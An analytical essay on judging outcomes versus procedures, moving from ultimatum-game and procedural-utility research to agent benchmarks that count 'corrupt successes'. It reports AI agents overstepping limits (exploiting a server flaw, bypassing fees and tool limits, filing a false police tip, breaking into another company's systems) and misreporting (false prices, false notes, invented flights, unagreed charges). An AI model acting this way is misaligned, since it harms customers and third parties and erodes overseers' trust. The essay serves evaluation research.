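In the original experiment, at least 16 of the 45 responders must have rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5 and accepted it when the alternative was 10/0. Both times, they chose between getting 2 while the proposer got 8 and both getting nothing. No V that depends only on the money can rank these two results differently in the two games. Falk and colleagues conclude that economists shouldn't define the utility of an action by its consequences alone, without regard to the alternatives.

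The final division also mattered. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, note that 18% of responders rejected an 8/2 split even when the proposer could offer nothing else. The proposer had made no unkind choice to punish, so these responders apparently disliked the inequality itself.

How responders used the alternatives is harder to determine. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* uses the original data to estimate the share that responders treated as their due. The estimate was about 2.5 when the alternative was 5/5 and about 1.3 when it was 10/0, so the same offer of 2 fell below the first benchmark but above the second.

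*Reciprocity models revisited* (2024) uses twelve games of this type to test measures of kindness, including a simpler one. This measure takes what the responder gets and subtracts the midpoint between the most and the least that the proposer could have given. When the alternative is 5/5, the 8/2 offer scores 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. With 10/0 it scores 2 − 1 = 1, and with no choice it scores 0. With 2/8 it scores 2 − 5 = −3, the lowest of the four, yet responders rejected it less often than when the alternative was 5/5. Güney and Newell suggest that responders excused the proposer because his only more generous option was unfair to himself.

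Incentives could explain the rejections, just as utilitarians use them to explain why history matters. Rejecting a mean offer can benefit you later if it earns you a reputation for toughness. The games were anonymous and the players met only once, but people may behave out of habit as if they will meet again. Güney and Newell therefore ran another experiment in which players weren't anonymous and met repeatedly. When 5/5 was available, responders rejected 8/2 in 52% of cases on average, compared with 60% in the one-off game. When the proposer had no choice, they rejected it in 49% of cases, compared with 14% in the one-off game. So reputation made a difference mainly when there was no unkind choice to punish.

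The differences down each column of the table are compatible with the axiom. The four games begin in different situations, and the axiom lets an evaluator use one V when an equal split is possible and another when it isn't.

In the last two columns, where the alternative was 5/5, 60% rejected the 8/2 offer when they thought a person had chosen it and 37% when nobody had. Only the way the offer was selected differed. If rejecting an offer counts as giving it a low score, these two groups of students didn't follow the axiom for states that record only the money. They may have been judging badly, as people do when a good result makes them think better of a decision, but a designer who relies on the axiom can't assume that users share it.

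Suppose the nursery's AI system has ten free weekly sessions to divide between two families, and gives one family eight and the other two. The second family did relatively well if the only other possible division was ten and none, but it has reason to complain if five each was possible. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the final timetable alone, because it doesn't include the rejected options. She can if she also has the starting data, even without a record of the system's steps. The second family may be less angry at software than at a head teacher who favoured her friends, but in the experiment without intentions, rejections still rose from 15% to 37% when 5/5 was available.

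### Being treated well

Frey and colleagues use the term procedural utility for the well-being people get from how decisions are made, beyond what the decisions bring them. They trace it to needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. A procedure that lets people state their case can meet these needs even when the decision goes against them. In a later article, *Beyond outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2005) distinguish three sources of procedural utility: the institutions that make decisions, activities people like or dislike for their own sake, and the way others treat them.

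In court arbitration in the United States, the court proposes an award, and the parties can accept it or go to trial. A 1993 study by Lind and others found that parties were more likely to accept a favourable award, as economists would expect, but that acceptance depended much more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair.

Swiss cantons provide a cleverer test, because some give citizens many more opportunities to vote on laws than others. Foreigners in the same canton live under the resulting policies but can't vote. If voting rights made people happier only through better policies, citizens and foreigners should benefit about equally. In interviews with more than 6,000 residents, stronger voting rights went with greater life satisfaction in both groups, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to procedural utility.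 The comparison controls for income, employment and other personal characteristics, but citizens may also benefit more because they vote for policies that favour them.

The same review cites a survey about a shortage of goods in which only 14% of respondents considered random allocation fair, so people may not welcome Diamond's coin. A price increase did better, although 73% thought it unfair, while only 24% objected to first come, first served. These answers are consistent with Broome's view, because his equal lottery is for people with equal claims, and customers who arrived early may believe that their claims are stronger. But a nursery that introduces a random draw because it is fair shouldn't expect parents to be pleased.

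Procedural utility need not refute the axiom. Frey and colleagues concede that one can call everything people value an outcome. They defend procedural utility as a separate category because economists in practice measure outcomes such as income and leave out how people feel about procedures. They compare it with transaction costs, which were always costs but became easier to study once they had a name. On this account, economists described the state too narrowly. A satisfied litigant is in a different state from an angry one, and an interviewer can find out which she is without knowing anything about the hearing.

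Procedural utility is therefore different from fairness itself. Suppose the nursery's AI system always takes the first name on the list but tells Ben's parents that he lost in a random draw. They believe it and feel exactly as they would have after a real draw. Their procedural utility is the same, but Ben would have had a chance only in the real draw. The system would still get full marks in a survey of parents. An evaluator who thinks this is the wrong result values the draw for something other than the feelings it produces, as Sandbu does with the friend's home-cooked dinner. She therefore has to look at how the system chose.

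### Summits and proofs

Two women stand on the summit of the same mountain. One climbed it and the other came by helicopter. If their task was to repair a weather station there, the helicopter was the better choice, since it is faster and leaves more energy for the repair. If their goal was to climb the mountain, only the first woman succeeded.

The philosopher Bernard Suits described goals of this kind in his book about games, *The Grasshopper* (1978). He argued that every game has a goal that people could describe and reach without its rules, such as crossing a finishing line first. A runner who cuts across the middle of the track can reach that goal but can't win the race, because winning means getting there by the permitted route. The rules forbid easier methods, and players accept these limits because they want the activity that the rules make possible.

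A description of what a climber wants should therefore include how she reaches the summit, which may not be evident from her state once she is there. A scoring rule that passes the climber and fails the helicopter passenger violates the axiom if states are snapshots, but satisfies it if states include the route. The climb differs from Diamond's toss in who decides that the route counts. Someone who sets herself a climb can change her mind and take the helicopter without being unfair to anyone, but the head of the nursery can't make the plain award fair by deciding that she doesn't care about Ben's chance.

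Mathematics has a similar distinction between an answer and a reason to believe it. Suppose a teacher asks for 16/64 in its lowest terms. One student divides the top and bottom by 16, another crosses out the two sixes, and both get 1/4. Crossing out the sixes also works for 26/65, which is 2/5, but it turns 163/326 into 13/32 instead of 1/2. An evaluator who only needs the value of 16/64 can give both answers full marks. But if the teacher wants to know whether the students can simplify fractions, the second student's answer is a lucky pass, because the method is unreliable.

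A final-state check can do more if the teacher asks for a proof. Suppose a student has to find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and might guess the answer, 10,000, from the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16. A proof could start with an n by n square of dots. To enlarge it to n + 1 by n + 1, you add n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner. That is 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number, so the first 100 odd numbers build a 100 by 100 square. The teacher can check every step of the submitted proof without knowing whether the student found it in a minute or after a week of false starts. For someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, "answer with a valid proof" is a good snapshot state, and the axiom causes no problem.

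The same trouble arises again when an AI system writes a proof for a student. The page is identical to the one she would have written herself. The most important difference is usually in the student, who may be unable to prove the next theorem. A teacher can discover this with a short test the following week. To that extent, the state was too thin, because it included the homework but not what the student had learned. For this reason, an AI tutor that supplies the whole proof should get a different score from one that gives a hint and waits, even if both sessions end with the same correct page.

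Now suppose the student already understands the proof completely and asks the AI system to write it only because she is tired. Her knowledge and the page are the same whether she or the system writes the proof. If she wants to compare the page with her own notes, the system has done what she asked. But if the teacher asked for the student's own work, the page doesn't meet the request, and a grader would need to know who wrote it.

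## Rule-breaking behind correct results in agent tests

A corrupt success is a run that reaches the required final state but breaks a rule the agent had to follow. The skipping agent's run was one, because the right customer got her refund without the identity check the airline requires. In 2026, two research groups read transcripts of agents that had passed τ-bench and τ²-bench, and both found many corrupt successes. Some of the broken rules protect customers' money, and others only concern the format of a message.

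### Four axes and a gate

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, scores the runs on four axes:

- Utility is whether the task succeeded, by the benchmark's own test.
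- Efficiency covers time, messages, tool calls and the amount of text the model processed.
- Interaction quality is how well the agent served the customer, for instance whether it answered her questions and respected her stated wishes.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent kept to the rules and told the truth.

Integrity has four parts. Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the rules. Policy faithfulness compares the rules with what the agent said about them. Data faithfulness compares what the tools returned with what the agent told the customer, and execution consistency compares what the agent claimed to do with what it did. GPT-5 judged each transcript and scored each part 0 or 1.

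A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on another. On the airline tasks, Mistral averaged 26 seconds, against 147 for GPT-5, and left a customer's question unanswered in only 1% of runs. But it misreported data such as a price or a flight time in 55% of runs.

The gated score multiplies the benchmark's 0 or 1 by six of these marks: the four parts of integrity, respect for the customer's wishes, and whether the agent answered her questions. A single 0 makes the gated score 0, so an agent that works fast and leaves the database correct still scores 0 if it makes a false statement. Cao and colleagues also report pass^4, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all four attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of succeeding in all four.

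| Model and tasks | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

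Mistral ranks above Kimi on the shop tasks by the benchmark's own score, but below it after gating. The other rankings stay the same, with GPT-5 first on both sets of tasks.

GPT-5 completed 87% of the shop tasks without a violation in at least one of four attempts, but only 24% in all four. So it could do most of the tasks within the rules, but not consistently. As with the cheated passes on Cybench, a corrupt success is therefore poor evidence that an agent can't do the task properly.

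Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. Leaving out the seven false alarms lowers the corrupt share only slightly, to 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and about 75% for Mistral. But this check covered only runs in which the judge had reported a violation, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations are a particular worry for GPT-5, which judged its own transcripts, because a model that misreads a rule while serving a customer may well misread it again as the judge.

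### What the agents did

The 131 airline runs contained 178 violations. The agent misstated a rule or a fact in 95 of them and breached policy in another 50, for example by offering compensation to a customer who didn't qualify. Its words didn't match its actions in 22, and it ignored the customer's wishes or a question in 11.

In a run by Kimi, a customer wanted to move his trip to the next day. The agent rebooked him correctly but told him that his second flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. In a run by GPT-5, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up, saw that she had a regular membership, and still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human who would take over. Neither mistake affected the database, so both runs passed.

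These two runs don't refute the axiom if the outcome includes the full state of the world. After the first run, a passenger expects to leave six hours too early, and after the second, an airline employee has a false note that could lead to an undeserved payment. The database doesn't record either fact. More than half of the violations were misstatements like these, and a final-state check could catch many of them if the state included what the customer believes when the conversation ends.

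Consent is harder to include. Mistral told a customer that a better cabin would cost him $69 more, and he agreed to pay that from his gift card, but the upgrade the agent then made cost $209. The run passed because the task's author had expected this upgrade to be charged to this card. The agent reported the $209 afterwards, so the customer may have known the real charge by the end. He could still complain that he had never agreed to it, even if he would have agreed when asked.

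Two runs of one task closely resemble the case of the checking and skipping agents. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the rules don't allow. GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket or change its date, then found her a new flight for $186. She accepted in the same message that ended the simulated conversation, so the agent never got a turn to book it. Mistral offered to cancel the ticket against the rules and quoted her a flight it had made up, but that conversation also ended before Mistral could act.

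Both runs left the database unchanged, and both passed. If GPT-5 had been able to book the new flight, it would have failed the test, because the task's author had not thought of a new booking and the scoring program treats any change to the database as an error.

Outcome-only scoring gives both runs a 1 and gated scoring gives both a 0, although most people would much rather deal with GPT-5 than Mistral. GPT-5 gets its 0 because it tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had refused, and because it didn't make the booking she had confirmed, though the simulator caused the second fault. Mistral gets its 0 for promising a forbidden cancellation and inventing a flight.

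### Text and a tool call in one message

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks an agent's runs against the agent's own instructions. A language model turns the instructions into a list of rules that a reader could check against a transcript, and further calls to a language model compare each run with the list. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which their developers have since replaced with stronger models.

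Claude got a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). In one of these, a customer had seven reservations and suspected that she had booked some by mistake. The agent found the two that conflicted with her other flights, cancelled them and secured the refunds. AgentPex gave this run 85 out of 100. It flagged subjective comments, which the airline bans, such as the remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The agent had also sent text and a tool call together in four messages, and it hadn't looked up the reservations again after cancelling.

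In Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations came from sending text and a tool call in the same message. The airline's instructions require each message to contain only one or the other. How worrying the 83% is depends a lot on how many of the 48 runs broke only this rule.

Whether such a breach deserves a lower score may depend on what the agent writes and how the software handles it. One possible reason for the rule is that an agent writes the text before it sees what the tool returns. If it announces "Your flight is cancelled" in the same message as the cancellation call and the call fails, it misleads the customer. Another is that an airline's software might discard any text that arrives with a tool call. But an agent that writes "I'll look that up" while it looks something up misleads nobody, and if the software displays the text, the customer is probably glad to know what is going on.

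One test is to ask who would be worse off if every agent always broke the rule. For the identity check, it would be the 200 travellers whose booking numbers strangers had obtained. For the "I'll look that up" rule, it is hard to name anyone. The ban on mental arithmetic falls in between. Claude skipped the required calculator 11 times, including once when it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. But in the procedure-aware study, Mistral told a customer that his total was $282 when the tool results implied $542.

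Somebody might still want to penalise harmless breaches because an agent that ignores small instructions may also ignore important ones. The three models in the AgentPex study give this no support:

| Model | Passed the benchmark | AgentPex score (0–100) | Text with a tool call | Skipped a required identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 57.6 | 449 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 62.6 | 29 | 0 |
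| o4-mini | 39% | 62.9 | 0 | 7 |

Of the three models, o4-mini was the only one that never broke the formatting rule, but also the only one that changed customers' accounts without confirming who they were. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, an airline that counted violations without considering what they were would have ranked o4-mini first, even though it skipped identity checks.

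AgentPex takes a weighted average of seven category marks, then caps the total at the lowest mark in a critical category so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a serious failure. Style rules belong to a critical category, but rules about the order of steps, such as confirming identity before changing an account, belong to one that affects only the average. A few chatty remarks can therefore cap an agent's score, while a skipped identity check can't unless AgentPex also counts it as a departure from the expected plan.

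The study weakens one practical argument for scoring only the outcome, that reading the transcripts costs too much. AgentPex costs about two cents per run, so checking every run in Microsoft's tests would cost roughly $2,300.

### Effects outside the state being checked

Agents with access to the open internet can affect things that no test database includes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems. They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

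On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site's page about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The police learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

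A scoring program that checks only whether the agent completed the form would give the same mark to a run on a private copy of the page and a run on the real one. The axiom doesn't require equal marks here, since only the second run leaves a false tip in police records. The program's description of the state is too narrow. But a tester can't record the state of every website an agent might reach, so she needs a rule about the agent's actions, such as a ban on submitting forms to real sites. Such a rule can be worth enforcing even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because it stands in for outcomes she can't observe.

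Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. For the police tip, that was partly luck, because it ended up in a spam folder. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work and raised a family's hopes. A score based on the actual outcome would deduct very little for the tip, while one based on what might have happened could deduct much more.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence": when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Outcome-only scoring would encourage this. If the data is behind a fee that the agent has no permission to pay, an agent that gets around the fee scores 1, while one that stops scores 0. Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed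 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Two agents and four ways to score them

Suppose an airline tests two agents on 100 requests each. Agent A succeeds in 80 runs and breaks a rule in 30 of those. Agent B succeeds in 65 and breaks a rule in 5 of those. A scores higher under outcome-only scoring, 80 to 65. Gated scoring counts only the successful runs in which the agent broke no rule, so B scores higher, 60 to 50.

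The airline could also subtract a penalty, λ, for each success that involved a broken rule. The totals are then

A: 80 − 30λ

B: 65 − 5λ.

The scores of A and B are equal when 15 = 25λ, so A scores higher if λ is below 0.6 and B scores higher if it is above. Outcome-only scoring sets λ = 0, and the gate sets λ = 1. With λ above 1, a corrupt success scores lower than a failure, which may be right if the agent lied to the customer to succeed.

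A fourth design reports successes and violations as separate numbers and leaves the weighing to the reader. The designs differ in what they assume about two runs that end with the same correct database:

| Design | Agent A | Agent B | Do the two runs get the same score? | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 80 | 65 | Always | A breach matters only if it changes the recorded state |
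| Gated | 50 | 60 | If both runs were clean or both broke a rule | No result makes up for a breach, and all breaches are equal |
| Penalty, λ = 0.3 | 71 | 63.5 | If both runs were clean or both broke a rule | A breach has a fixed price in successes |
| Multi-part | 80 successes, 30 with a breach | 65 successes, 5 with a breach | On the first number always, on the second not always | Nobody has to agree on a price in advance |

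Only the first design satisfies instrumental invariance when the state is just the database. The gate and the penalty satisfy it once the state includes a bit recording whether the agent broke a rule.

An airline that cares only about results can still choose a λ above 0 by estimating the long-run harm from a breach. Suppose A's 30 breaches were all skipped identity checks and, as before, 0.2% of requests come from strangers. If cancelling a flight for a stranger does as much harm as H correct refunds do good, each skipped check has an expected harm of 0.002H. This reaches 0.6 when H = 300, so the airline should prefer B if H is above 300 and A otherwise. Someone who thinks that skipping the check also wrongs the customer, whatever the odds, will want a higher λ, but she can't work out how much higher by counting stolen bookings.

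By the same calculation, GPT-5 ranks first in the procedure-aware study for every λ from 0 upwards, because it had the most successes and the fewest corrupt ones on both sets of tasks. Kimi likewise beats Mistral on the airline tasks for every such λ. Only their order on the shop tasks depends on λ. Out of 100 shop runs, Mistral had about 68 successes, 52 of them corrupt, and Kimi had about 61, 34 of them corrupt, so the two tie at λ = 7/18, or about 0.39. Kimi ranks higher if a corrupt success is worth less than about 61% of a clean one.

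A multi-part report would have been enough to identify GPT-5 as the best of the three without any agreement on λ, but it can't settle the choice between A and B. An airline that installs one of them implicitly decides whether λ is above or below 0.6.

### Problems with gates and penalties

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats trivial and serious violations alike, and they suggest grading violations by the risk they create. The problem is bigger for an agent that learns from its scores. After one violation, a run's gated score is 0 and can't go lower. If the gate includes the rule about text and tool calls, an agent that breaks it in the first message gets the same score whether or not it lies about the refund in the tenth. Adding a minor rule to a gate can therefore weaken the incentive to obey the major ones.

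Adding rules to a gate also makes it fail more clean runs because of the judge's mistakes. Suppose each check wrongly reports a violation in 2% of clean runs, and these errors are independent. With six checks, the gate fails 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of clean runs. AgentPex extracted 104 rules from the airline's instructions in just two of its categories, and with a separate check for each, the gate would fail 88% of clean runs. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which would make the figure lower, but a long list of rules still needs a very accurate judge.

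Penalties avoid the first problem, since each further breach can lower the score further, but they can count the same breach twice. Sharma and colleagues note that the rule about text and tool calls can end up on two of AgentPex's lists, as a rule about the order of steps and as a rule about the form of replies. An agent that breaks it once then loses points twice. A gate avoids this because a second 0 leaves the product unchanged.

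### Choosing the rules

A gate can also use a short list written for each task, as Salesforce's CRMAgentBench does. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, calls a correct final state necessary but not sufficient. A run passes only if the agent used the right tools with the right arguments in the right order, reached the right final state, changed nothing else, and took no forbidden action.

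Banerjee gives two examples of runs that should fail. In the first, the agent refunds the correct invoice but also alters another customer's record. A final-state check would catch that if it compared the whole database. In the second, the agent finds the right data about a marketing campaign after calling a forbidden tool. If that call only read data, comparing databases would not reveal it, so the benchmark has to inspect the tool calls.

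Requirements about the order of steps are the most likely to be arbitrary, but a hard task in CRMAgentBench shows when they make sense. The agent has to report the return on a campaign without being told the campaign's ID, and the benchmark checks that it looked up the ID before using it. An agent that used the ID first must have guessed it, so checking the order helps separate a reliable method from a lucky one. The best model's success rate was 66% on the hard tasks and 96% on the easy ones, though the hard tasks are also harder in other ways.

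The company that deploys an agent is the obvious choice to write its rules, because it knows why each rule exists and has to answer for the results, but its interests sometimes differ from the customer's. For example, an airline could tell its agent to offer a voucher before mentioning a refund. An agent that told customers about the refund right away would score badly, even though it treated them well. A score based on the company's rules measures obedience to the company, so a benchmark that presents it as a measure of good service needs to include the customer's interests too. Customers would probably want rules that require the agent to tell the truth and to ask before spending their money, and some rules come from the law, whatever the airline prefers.

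Sometimes no person chose the rule. The run with the two cancelled reservations lost points partly because the agent didn't look them up again afterwards. That step was part of a plan that a language model had predicted from the task and the instructions. Sharma and colleagues reasonably defend the step by pointing out that tools can fail without reporting an error. But the second lookup achieves nothing if the cancellation tool reliably confirms success, so someone who knows the tool should decide whether to require it.

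A fair test also has to give the agent the rules it will enforce, so both groups of researchers work mainly from written instructions. Cao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow. Instructions also mix commands with advice, and Sharma and colleagues would like developers to mark which is which. They warn that people who get an alert for every stylistic slip will stop paying attention and may then miss a skipped identity check.

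A designer can avoid much of the arbitrariness by stating what a rule protects and accepting any method that protects it equally well, such as either way of confirming a customer's identity. Reporting results for each rule separately would also let buyers apply their own priorities. For example, an airline whose software loses any text sent with a tool call would have had good reason to avoid Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An airline worried about strangers who have customers' booking numbers would have avoided o4-mini, although it had the highest overall AgentPex score.
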